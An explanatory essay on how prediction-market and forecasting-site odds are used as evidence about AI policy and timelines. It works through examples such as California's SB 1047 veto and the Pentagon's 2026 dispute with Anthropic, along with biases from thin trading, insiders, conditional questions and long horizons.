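# Using prediction markets as evidence about AI timelines and AI policy

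## What the odds are and how AI writers use them

A prediction market is an exchange on which people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. When a contract that pays $1 on the passage of a bill trades at 30 cents, most readers take the price to mean that the bill has a 30% chance of passing. The case for such markets goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people better than any central planner can. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system that would use markets to judge whether policies achieve their stated aims. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) traces this history to the present, when people trade billions of dollars' worth of contracts a month on the two big public exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi.

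Writers on AI quote these numbers for the chance that a law passes, that a company does something, or that AI reaches some level of ability. The best-known of these writers is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and posts as thezvi. He and others draw mostly on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. "Odds" here means the probability that any of these four sites displays, though they calculate it in quite different ways.

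### Where the numbers come from

Traders on Manifold bet with mana, a play-money currency that they cannot convert to cash under Manifold's rules. The company says they compete for prestige and a sense of progression. Any user can write a question and pay mana to open it, and Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that the whole initial fee goes into a pool that others trade against. A formula called an automated market maker always quotes a price, so traders never have to wait for a partner.

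Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* says that Yes/No markets opened after 15 March 2022 use a formula that holds constant a weighted geometric mean of the Yes and No shares in the pool. Suppose the pool has 100 of each, equally weighted, so the site shows 50%. A trader then spends 100 mana on Yes. This adds 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares to the pool, and the trader takes out Yes shares until the product of the two amounts is back at 10,000. That leaves 50 Yes and 200 No shares in the pool. The trader has 150 Yes shares, each worth one mana if the event happens, and the site now shows 80%, which is the proportion of No shares in the pool. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same bet would have moved the odds only to about 55%. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably, and traders call a market with little liquidity thin.

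Forecasters on Metaculus don't trade or stake money. They enter probabilities, and the site shows a "community prediction", which is the median of those forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus scores forecasters by rules that start from the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, as its *Scores FAQ* explains. With a log score, someone who believes an event is 30% likely can expect the best score by entering 30%, so exaggerating lowers their score on average.

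On Polymarket and Kalshi people trade real money, and the "probability" is usually the midpoint between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Most of the trading is unrelated to policy. By Asterisk's count, sport makes up roughly 90% of the volume on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket, while a few dozen markets on AI have drawn about $25 million. Neither exchange lets ordinary users write their own questions, which probably explains much of Manifold's prominence in writing about AI. On Manifold, someone who wants odds on a state bill can post the question and have them within minutes. It is still unclear whether real money produces more accurate odds than mana, Manifold's play money. The Asterisk article, by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, found too few questions in common between the sites to compare them properly.

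### Why a price can pass for a probability

Manifold's *FAQ* gives the basic argument for why prices should improve. If a price is wrong, anyone who knows better can profit by betting against it, and the bet pushes the price toward the better estimate. The argument doesn't explain what the price measures when people continue to disagree.

Under standard assumptions, the market price is the traders' average belief, weighted by their wealth. The main assumption is that each trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common model of someone who wants to grow a bankroll without ever risking all of it. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q*, facing a price *p*, then buys *w*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] Yes contracts, where a negative number means a bet on No. Every Yes contract needs a No on the other side, so the purchases must sum to zero, which happens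 only when *p* is the average of the *q*'s weighted by the *w*'s.

If nine people with $100 each believe the chance is 10%, and a tenth with $100 believes it is 80%, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by money, or 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. At that price the optimist spends about $76 on 446 Yes contracts, and the nine sceptics together spend about $371 on the matching No contracts.

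The economist Charles Manski objected that this depends on how people bet. If the same ten people were indifferent to risk and staked everything they had, the price would settle at 10%, and an outsider who saw only that price could conclude only that their average belief was between 1% and 19%. A Metaculus-style median of the ten, all forecasting on the same day, would also be 10%. The same opinions can thus produce 17% or 10%, which is a good reason not to make much of a few points' difference between two sites.

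Weighting by money has an advantage when traders built up their stakes by winning earlier bets, because it gives more influence to people who have been right before. But it also gives more influence to traders who are rich or who care a great deal about the subject.

A reader who goes from "the market says 30%" to "I should believe 30%" therefore relies on four premises:

1. The price reflects what the traders believe.
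2. It still does so when the event is years away.
3. The question the traders priced is the question the reader cares about.
4. The traders' errors do not lean one way.

One premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a busy market full of sensible people may accurately price a badly worded question, so the reader gets a precise answer to a different question. Metaculus avoids some of the problems with money, but it still depends on forecasters reporting what they believe, and the other three premises apply to it unchanged.

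### What AI writers do with the odds

The simplest way to use a market is to cite its probability that something will happen. In December 2025, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* put the chance that New York's AI safety bill would become law at 80%, citing a Manifold market with moderate liquidity. It added that the market would count the bill as law even if amendments had substantially weakened it, and declined to estimate the chance of such amendments. The 80% was therefore at best an upper limit on the chance that New York would get a strong law. The bill did become law, and Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* resolved that way.

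Odds also help a writer judge how much of a surprise some piece of news is. When models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Mowshowitz pointed out in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that prediction markets had thought gold unlikely that year. He took this as a reason for people to revise their picture of where AI was heading. (Scott Alexander made a similar use of markets in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, to gauge the damage when the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.)

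The Olympiad price had fallen to about 26% from 50% a week earlier, and one commenter attributed the drop to the fact that no lab had said it was trying. On this account, much of the No side was betting that no lab would try. If so, the 26% combined a judgment about what AI could do with a guess about what companies would attempt and announce, and the result was less surprising as evidence of AI's ability than a 26% chance would imply.

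Mowshowitz's most deliberate use of markets is to turn vague claims into checkable ones. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with ten predictions for the coming year. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, Mowshowitz opened Manifold markets on them. He wrote down his own estimates first, so the prices would not anchor him, and revised them after early trading. His resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, relied on the report's own grading a year later. If the report gave no grade, he would put the exact wording to Anthropic's strongest model. He quoted a Manifold price for five of the ten predictions.

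| Prediction for 2026 | His first estimate | Manifold | His revised estimate | Report's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery end to end | 35% | 60% | 50% | Partial |
| A Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard | 55% | 34% | 40% | Hit |
| Opposition to data centers sways certain US elections | 15% | 41% | 25% | Partial |
| "AI neutrality" emerges as a foreign policy doctrine | 20–25%, read strictly | 29% | No change | Miss |
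| Trump issues an unconstitutional order banning state AI laws | 25% | 19% | Slightly lower | Partial |

He never moved his forecast all the way to the market price. He closed 15 points of a 21-point gap on the leaderboard question, 15 of 25 on scientific discovery, and 10 of 26 on data centers. He treated each price as a forecast of both what would happen and how the question would be graded. He allowed that the traders might have a better sense than he did of what would count as swaying an election, and he read the 60% on discovery as optimism about the grading as well as the science.

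The results depended a lot on the grader. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the ten predictions as two hits, three misses and five "partials", but a Yes/No market has no natural way to score a partial. The leaderboard prediction counted as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a single leaderboard, for web development, in July 2026. That does not contradict Mowshowitz, who had said he would bet heavily against a Chinese lab having the best model at any point in the year.

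The executive order is the most awkward of the five. Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and Manifold's *SOAI#10* rose from 19% to 82% at some point before the grading. One buyer at 81% conceded that the order's unconstitutionality was debatable but expected the report to mark the prediction as fulfilled, which was a sensible reason to buy under those rules. But the report's scorecard now words the prediction as an order that the Supreme Court finds unconstitutional, and grades it as partial because the Court had made no such ruling. Anyone who had quoted the 82% as the chance that the order was unconstitutional would have mistaken a bet on the report's grading for a legal opinion, and would also have wrongly assumed that the prediction's wording would stay the same.

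### The California bill

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required companies spending more than $100 million on an AI model to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Mowshowitz supported it, wrote about it at length in 2024, and ran a Manifold market on it, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* The criteria were tighter than those for the New York bill. A substantively similar bill would count as Yes, but one weakened until it did essentially nothing would not. People could trade this market in mana or in Sweepcash, a second currency that gave them a chance at cash prizes.

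After California's legislature passed the bill, the odds of a veto hovered around 50%, and people argued online over whether that made sense. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78* that the outcome would depend on Governor Gavin Newsom, because the legislature never overrides a veto, and that Newsom was not saying what he would do.

The person who started the discussion pointed out that about 15% of bills are vetoed and asked why this one should be so different. One reply put the chance of a veto at 80%, because Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly opposed the bill, which was very unusual for a state matter, and Newsom had little to gain by angering her or the technology companies. Another participant guessed 60%, noting that seven Democrats had voted against the bill and several more had not voted, which looked like a lot for a bill that had reached the governor. He was also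 one of the largest holders of No shares on Manifold, and he said that position was largely an emotional hedge. Without that motive, he said, he would have bet much less, though still on No.

An emotional hedge is a bet on an outcome the bettor dreads, so that bad news comes with a payout. Such a bet is reasonable, but it breaks the link between stake and belief that the money-weighted average depends on. One man who thought a veto was only somewhat more likely than not influenced the price as if he were nearly sure of it.

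Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the market resolved No the same day. This single veto is only weak evidence that the forecaster's 80% chance of a veto was more accurate than the market's 50%. The veto was 1.6 times as likely if the 80% forecast was right, so an observer who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now put about 62% on the forecaster's and 38% on the market's. The veto is stronger evidence against the bare 15% base rate, since it was more than three times as likely at 50% and more than five times as likely at 80%. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, can only be measured over many questions. Twenty bills priced at 50% would start to distinguish the two views, because we would expect about ten vetoes, give or take two or three, if the prices were sound, and about sixteen if the true chance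 of a veto was 80%.

We also can't judge from the veto whose reasoning was good. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the message in full, did not believe that explanation at all, and thought the real causes were some mixture of worry about the industry, lobbying, and presidential ambition. If observers still can't agree on why Newsom vetoed the bill, the outcome can hardly confirm anyone's theory of what he was going to do.

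### Five conditions for a working market

Mowshowitz had views on what makes such prices trustworthy well before he wrote weekly about AI. In 2018, he drew on his experience as a sports bettor to list five things a market needs to thrive.

The outcome needs an exact definition that covers unlikely cases, because otherwise traders fight over the rules and leave. The market should pay out within days, or a few weeks at most. He observed that bettors typically put about ten times as much on an ordinary game as on the same team's number of wins over the season. The bet should also be unlikely to be cancelled. He used to like a baseball bet that combined all of a day's games, but a single rained-out game would cancel it, along with profits he thought he had locked in. A conditional question, which is void unless some other event happens first, carries the same risk, and it may tie up a trader's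 money for years before anyone knows whether the bet counts.

His fourth condition concerns hidden information. Traders who suspect that someone on the other side already knows the answer will stay away, even though the insider's trades make the price more accurate. The last condition is that some people have a reason to trade at a poor price, such as hedgers, loyal fans, gamblers, or a sponsor who subsidises the market. Without them, well-informed traders have nobody to win money from. The SB 1047 trader with his emotional hedge was one of these people. His bet moved the price away from the average of traders' beliefs, but it also gave anyone who expected Newsom to sign a reason to bet.

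## Thin trading, hidden information and conditional questions in AI policy markets

A hedge like that one moves the odds more when the market has less liquidity. In a Manifold pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares, a 50-mana bet on Yes moves the odds from 50% to 69%. With 10,000 of each, the same bet moves them only to about 50.2%.

Traders also have less reason to correct mistakes in a thin market. Suppose the true chance is 50% and a careless bet has pushed the small pool to 69%. A better-informed trader can bring it back to 50% by spending about 33 mana on 83 No shares, which are worth about 42 mana on average. The expected profit from removing a 19-point error is about 8 mana, which is little reward for reading the bill. Moving the large pool to 69% takes a 5,000-mana bet, and a trader who corrects it can expect to make about 830 mana.

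Real AI policy questions are often closer to the small pool. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a question about 2026, stood at 26% with 34 traders. One was a bot that posts the reasons for its trades. It had held a 20-mana bet on No, based on a 12% estimate that was 48 days old. After news in May, it switched to a 20-mana bet on Yes at about 31%, because a Google model with web search now estimated the chance at 45%. It cited reports that the White House was studying an order to vet new AI models before release and that a Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks.

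The first reason is sound, but the GUARD Act probably has no bearing on the question. Under the resolution criteria, a safety requirement counts only if it applies because of a model's general capability, which excludes rules aimed at a particular application or audience. The price had also risen 12 points on the news before the bot bought. The 26% figure could still be right, but someone who had followed the news and read the criteria seems to have little reason to defer to it.

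Real money doesn't guarantee a busy market either. On Polymarket, a contract on whether the Pentagon would lift a penalty on the AI company Anthropic by 8 May 2026 fell from 34 cents to 6 cents in a day on $928 of trading. Orrery's tracking page, *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by May 8?*, showed a 7-cent gap between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. If 6 cents was the midpoint, the implied probability was anywhere from about 2.5% to 9.5%. The price history started only the day before, so the 34 cents was probably an opening quote at which hardly anyone had traded.

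Even a contract with more trading can have several prices at once. In autumn 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a stock-market debut at $1.5 to $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056 for a guaranteed $1 payout. Other parts of the same page showed 62.8% and 68% for the same outcome. These differences hardly matter for a rough idea of what traders expect, but they are a reason to ignore a three-point move.

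### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic, which would not allow its AI model, Claude, to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to grant the military unrestricted access. Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The government had never declared an American company a supply chain risk.

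Mowshowitz called the prediction markets on the dispute "highly inefficient". A supply-chain-risk declaration was priced at 37% on Kalshi and 22% on Polymarket, though he considered the two questions nearly the same. A trader could buy Yes on Polymarket for 22 cents and No on Kalshi for 63 cents, or 85 cents in total. The pair would pay $1 if both sites settled the same way, and either nothing or $2 if they didn't.

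| Polymarket settles | Kalshi settles | The pair pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1 |
| No | No | $1 |
| Yes | No | $2 |
| No | Yes | Nothing |

If the two questions are the same, the trader makes 15 cents on 85 cents, a return of nearly 18%, whatever Hegseth does. If they differ, the trade loses money on average only if the probability of No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi exceeds the probability of the reverse by more than 15 percentage points.

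Mowshowitz did not name the contracts, but Polymarket's was probably "Will Pete Hegseth ban Claude by March 31?" According to Accrue's page of the same name, it would settle as Yes if the Pentagon ended its business with Anthropic or broadly banned Claude among its staff or contractors. Polymarket Explorer's copy of the rules adds that an official announcement was enough, even if the ban took effect later.

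On those terms, Polymarket's contract looks easier to satisfy, because the Pentagon could drop Anthropic without applying the label, so it should have cost more than Kalshi's. The main legitimate explanation for the gap is a later deadline on Kalshi, whose contract would then have paid out if the label was applied in April, while Polymarket's would not. A very narrow label might also not have counted as a ban. Unless the contracts differed in some such way, Mowshowitz's complaint was fair.

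Gaps like this can last even when traders notice them. A trader who buys both sides pays the asking price on each, so spreads of six or seven cents per contract would use up nearly half of the 15-cent gap before any fees. The quoted price may hold for only a few hundred dollars' worth of contracts. The trader also needs money on both exchanges, and Polymarket sends Americans to a separate site.

The risk that the two sites would settle differently was real. A few weeks earlier, traders had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl, where she appeared on stage but arguably didn't perform. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket settled its contract as Yes, while Kalshi paid 26 cents on Yes and 74 cents on No. Anyone who had bought No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi, expecting one of the two to pay a full dollar, got back 26 cents. Polymarket settles disputes by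 a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and losing traders do not always accept the result. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes a backlash against one such vote.

As the deadline approached, Polymarket's odds on Claude reached 49% on Thursday night and fell back to 25% by Friday morning, with more than $345,000 traded in all. Benzinga's *Hegseth's Anthropic Ultimatum Expires Today* (2026) interpreted the drop as a sign that bettors expected a compromise. That evening, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with it (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026).

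Polymarket's contract settled as Yes. If this was the contract Mowshowitz had in mind, the 85-cent pair made at least 15 cents however Kalshi's contract settled, because the Polymarket half paid a dollar. An event with a 25% chance should happen about one time in four, so the outcome doesn't discredit the price. But the last big price move before the announcement was in the wrong direction, and anyone who reported it as news about the Pentagon's intentions misled their readers.

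Manifold users then argued about whether Anthropic had been designated a supply chain risk. In Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?*, the answer "Anthropic is designated as a supply chain risk" resolved Yes based on Hegseth's post. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon had not formally adopted the designation, and the question's creator asked for the answer to be reopened until someone reported the legal paperwork. In a larger market, Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?*, one trader objected to a similar resolution and estimated perhaps a 15% chance that the designation would never happen. Someone then added a stricter answer requiring a contracting document or an entry on the government's exclusion list.

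The Pentagon's letters to Anthropic were dated 3 March, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), and the trader enforcing the stricter answer doubted that even these would count. Within a week, "designated" could mean a post, a letter or a procurement document, so traders who agreed about what Hegseth would do could still have disagreed about the price.

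### Did the designation hurt Anthropic?

A few days after Hegseth's post, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that Polymarket's odds of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 had fallen from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. On Ventuals, where people trade a contract that tracks the company's expected value, that value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to its earlier level. Without these markets, Alexander would not have considered that the designation might do little harm. After seeing them, he "basically" believed it.

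He also had reasons that did not depend on the prices. Lawyers thought the law let the Pentagon restrict the use of Claude only on Pentagon contracts, which would leave Anthropic's other business alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a lot of money at stake in Anthropic, and they had good lobbyists. Traders in one market also put the chance that the designation would stick at just 28%.

Alexander could trust these markets without denying Mowshowitz's complaint, because he was mostly looking at price changes. If a contract is always priced five points too high, the error cancels out when an observer compares its Monday and Friday prices, but not when they compare Kalshi's price with Polymarket's.

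Still, the Polymarket figures imply more harm than the drop from 90% to 83% suggests, because the 90% already included the possibility of a ban. On the Friday morning, traders put the chance of a ban at 25%. If they would have given the valuation an 83% chance after a ban, they must have given it about 92% without one, since 0.25 × 83 + 0.75 × 92 is about 90. On these numbers, the ban doubled the chance that Anthropic would fall short, from about 8% to 17%. This calculation counts everything that happened that weekend as an effect of the ban, including a burst of publicity that took Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Some of that publicity came from the dispute, so it isn't obvious whether to include it in the ban's effect.

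Later events mostly supported Alexander's reading. The formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Mowshowitz considered the letter illegal but wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that it would not do too much damage to the company. In May, a private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, nearly twice the threshold in the Polymarket contract. The company might have been worth even more without the dispute, but no market covered that question.

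There was no simple answer to whether the designation "stuck", because the Pentagon had used two statutes and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, a California court threw out one designation, a ruling the government is appealing, while a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. In September, the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded that the label was still in place. A reader who took the 28% as the chance that Anthropic would remain shut out of military work would have been badly misled. In March, one forecaster on Metaculus separated the two questions, putting the chance that a designation would still be in force on 1 May at 43% and the chance that Anthropic would still be blocked in practice at 91%.

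### Traders who already know

Some people in the Pentagon presumably knew more about Hegseth's plans than ordinary Polymarket traders did. Trades by such insiders make the price more accurate but, as Mowshowitz warned in 2018, scare other traders off.

A simple model shows how informed traders widen the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose public information makes a contract worth 50 cents. One trader in ten already knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. When the answer is Yes, 55% of orders are purchases, and when it is No, 45% are. A purchase is therefore mild evidence for Yes, so a dealer who sells at 50 cents loses money on average. To break even, the dealer has to charge 55 cents and can pay only 45 cents to people who want to sell. If half of the traders know the outcome, those prices become 75 and 25 cents.

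When insiders trade, the price moves quickly toward the truth, but hedgers and ordinary forecasters pay a wider gap between buying and selling prices on every trade. As they leave, informed traders make up a larger share of those who remain, so the gap widens again. Eventually the insiders may have nobody to trade with, and their knowledge stays out of the price.

Questions about AI companies are especially exposed to insider trading, since many employees know a release date before it is public. Exchanges have taken different positions on it. Solflare's *What sector will Anthropic be assigned to in the S&P 500?* reproduces terms for a Kalshi contract that bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. Jason Brow's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* reports that Polymarket had no rule against insider trading in January 2026, and that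 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, argued that the chance of profit gets people to reveal what they know. The article followed a suspiciously well-timed bet that made more than $400,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The economist Justin Wolfers helped make the academic case for freeing prediction markets from restrictions. He reconsidered it in July 2026 in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They’ve Become*, published in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. A White House teleprompter operator had just made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say. Wolfers warned that traders in any market could be betting against someone with inside knowledge like this, and that markets can stop working once people understand the risk. He thought sensible regulation could fix the problem.

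He also regretted that sports betting dominated the markets, because of the harm that compulsive gambling does. But he still held that market odds had been more accurate than the polls and the pundits on elections. His complaint is mainly about what the exchanges do to their customers, so someone who only reads the prices can accept all of it and still use them.

### Does it matter that mana isn't money?

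Play money might not be much of a handicap if real money attracts insiders and gamblers. The classic study, *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), by Emile Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy.

Football, however, is close to an ideal test, because games are played every week, everyone agrees who won, and fans study the teams without being paid. The football result makes it hard to dismiss Manifold just because it uses mana, but it does not show that 34 people will accurately price a question about a federal statute.

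The larger Manifold market on the Anthropic dispute, with 566 traders, did reasonably well. It gave a 76% chance that a court would grant an injunction against the designation, and that answer later resolved Yes. But it gave only a 73% chance of an injunction against the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon. An injunction against the designation would be an injunction against the department, so the second probability should have been at least as high as the first. The three-point error is small, but it persisted in a busy market where traders could see both numbers on the same page.

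### Would the law help?

Even when a market is busy, its price is accurate and nobody has inside information, the odds that a bill will pass measure only its political prospects, not its merits. When SB 1047 traded at about 50%, the price was a forecast of whether Governor Newsom would sign it. People who thought the bill would prevent disasters and people who thought it would ruin the industry could agree on that forecast.

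To find out what traders think a law would do, someone has to ask a pair of conditional questions, such as "If SB 1047 becomes law, will AI cause a disaster by 2030?" and the same question about what happens if the governor vetoes the bill. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would have voided any question of the first kind, and traders would have got their stakes back. The chance of a refund reduces the reward for careful work, because a trader who finds a 10-cent error in a question with a 50% chance of being void can expect to gain only 5 cents.

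The more serious problem is that both prices can be accurate and still mislead readers about the law's effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance of alarming signs from AI systems before the governor decides, and he is much more likely to sign the bill if he sees them.

| | Alarming signs | No alarming signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance the governor signs | 90% | 30% |
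| Chance of disaster with the law | 15% | 3% |
| Chance of disaster without it | 20% | 4% |

In both situations the law cuts the risk by a quarter. But the governor signs 42% of the time, and 43% of those signings follow alarming signs, compared with about 3% of his vetoes. Traders who know all the numbers in the table, but not which situation they are in, will price a disaster at 8.1% if he signs and 4.6% if he vetoes. Reading the difference between those prices as the law's effect would suggest that the law nearly doubles the risk. In fact, it lowers the risk from 7.2%, if he were certain to veto, to 5.4%, if he were certain to sign.

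Advocates of futarchy face this problem because they want to choose policies by comparing such pairs of prices. One remedy is to ask the questions late, when traders have seen everything the governor has seen. Traders then learn nothing new about the danger from his signature, and the difference between the prices comes from the law itself. This would have been difficult with SB 1047, since Newsom was keeping his thinking to himself. A more reliable remedy is to decide a small share of cases by coin toss and void the questions in all the others. Traders would then have to price the law's own effect, but they would nearly always get their stakes back with no profit, and a governor would have to agree to let a coin toss decide.

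## Distant questions: locked-up money, payouts after a catastrophe and the definition of AGI

A trader who gets a full refund after five years has still lost the interest the money could have earned, which economists call the opportunity cost of the stake. Traders face this cost on every distant question, conditional or not, which makes it less safe to assume that the price reflects what they believe.

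Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if some event happens, and the exchange pays no interest. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would turn each dollar into about $1.22 over those five years. If she is indifferent to risk, she buys a contract only when she expects it to pay at least 1.22 times its price on average. If she thinks the event has a 10% chance, she expects a Yes contract to pay 10 cents on average, so she buys it only below about 8 cents. She expects a No contract to pay 90 cents on average, so she buys it only below about 74 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price above about 26 cents. She doesn't trade when the Yes price is between 8 and 26 cents.

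That range extends 16 points above her own estimate and only 2 points below it, because No contracts cost more than Yes contracts when an event is unlikely. At a price of 20 cents, correcting a two-cent error earns 10% on a Yes contract but only 2.5% on a No contract, which costs 80 cents. Traders therefore have more reason to correct a price that is too low than one that is too high. For a likely event, Yes contracts cost more, so the reverse is true. In both cases, the errors that remain mostly bring the price closer to 50%.

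Even a trader who is certain that the event won't happen shouldn't pay more than 82 cents for No on this contract. So traders who care only about profit and can earn the 4% elsewhere won't bet against the event once the market probability is below 18%. A five-year market that shows 5% depends on traders with some other motive.

### How large is the bias?

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, developed this model and tested it on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the now-closed exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. It was also much stronger in politics, where events at those two prices happened 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. Page and Clemen could not explain the difference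 but suggested that political markets might attract more people who want to manipulate the price. They found no sign that heavier trading reduced the bias.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises Page and Clemen's result as a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points when more than 100 days remain, but Page and Clemen don't give that range. Their gap for events priced at 20 cents is 4.7 points, but over all horizons. The only 10.9 in their results is the percentage of political events priced at 20 cents that happened, which makes that gap 9.1 points. The figures they give amount to gaps of 5 to 7 points overall and 9 to 13 points in politics.

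Maresca's own estimate is far smaller. It comes from 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. Every trader started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws from the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. The traders had ten rounds to trade, then put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a riskier one resembling the stock market. Half of the markets resolved after four days and half after two years. Half of each group paid about 4% annual interest on positions.

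Without interest, the final price missed the true probability by an average of 2.0 points in the four-day markets and 2.8 points in the two-year markets. The difference was 0.72 points, while Maresca's version of the theory had predicted about 6. Paying interest reduced the difference by about 83%. Interest had a larger effect on participation, which Maresca measured as the share of traders' wealth held in contracts at the end. In the two-year markets, interest raised that share from 16.9% to 61.6%, compared with 74.9% in the four-day markets.

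Unlike with trading records, Maresca knew the true probabilities in the simulation and gave traders the same quality of information at both horizons, so the 0.72 points come from the horizon alone. Maresca thinks much of the apparent bias in real markets may be ordinary uncertainty about distant events. That can't be the whole explanation, because a lack of information should keep prices further from 0% and 100% without making events priced at 20% happen only 15% of the time.

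Simulated traders can't show how people treat their own savings, and these ones don't seem to have cared much about opportunity cost. At 4% a year, even someone certain of No should refuse to buy it on a two-year contract if Yes is priced below about 7.5%. The final prices for the 5% events were mostly close to 5%, so some traders were probably accepting a worse return than the safe asset offered. Real people sometimes do this too. Page and Clemen saw trades on Intrade that made no sense as investments, and suspected that the traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. But Maresca also dropped the most cautious traders after pilot runs in which they rarely bet, whereas a real exchange has to attract its traders. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, by a developer of a play-money site, describes a Kalshi market resolving in 2030 that had only a few thousand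 dollars in trades and open orders.

The exchanges have started to pay a return on locked-up money. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on cash and open positions in October 2024, and its help page now gives a variable rate of 3.5%. Polymarket pays 4% in certain markets, but none of those it lists is about AI. They cover elections, whether various world leaders stay in office and a ceasefire in Ukraine.

For the trader who believes the probability is 10%, interest at 3.5% would shrink the range of prices at which she won't trade from 8–26% to about 10–13%, assuming the price doesn't change. If she would otherwise buy stocks and expects them to return 10% a year, she still wouldn't trade at any price between 7% and 37%. Intrade also paid interest, on balances above $20,000, and the bias persisted. One explanation Page and Clemen offer is that the best traders could earn far more than a bank's interest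 rate by betting on something that resolved sooner.

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so the opportunity cost of locking it up shouldn't distort the site's community prediction, but they do have to wait for their scores. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is scheduled to resolve on 24 December 2199 unless such a system appears first. Someone who spends a weekend improving a forecast on it may wait years to find out whether the effort was worthwhile, when they could have worked on questions that resolve next month.

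### Payouts after a catastrophe

Anyone who bets that AI will cause a disaster gets paid only in a world where the disaster has happened, and money may not be worth much there. Let *q* be the chance of the disaster and *k* the value of a dollar after it, compared with a dollar if it never happens. A trader who buys Yes at price *p* gains 1 − *p* dollars in the disaster, each worth *k*, and otherwise loses *p* dollars. She breaks even when

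*qk*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p*, which gives *p* = *qk* / (*qk* + 1 − *q*).

If the true chance is 20% and money is worth a quarter as much after the disaster (*k* = 0.25), the price is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%. If money is worth nothing, as it would be after human extinction, the price is zero whatever the true chance. A reader can't work out the true chance from the price without knowing *k*. A price of 6% implies a 20% chance if *k* is a quarter, but only an 11% chance if *k* is a half.

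Outcomes other than disaster can also distort prices. If AGI made everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter less to winning traders, so contracts on its early arrival would be too cheap. Those contracts might instead be too expensive if AGI put most people out of work, because an extra dollar might then matter more.

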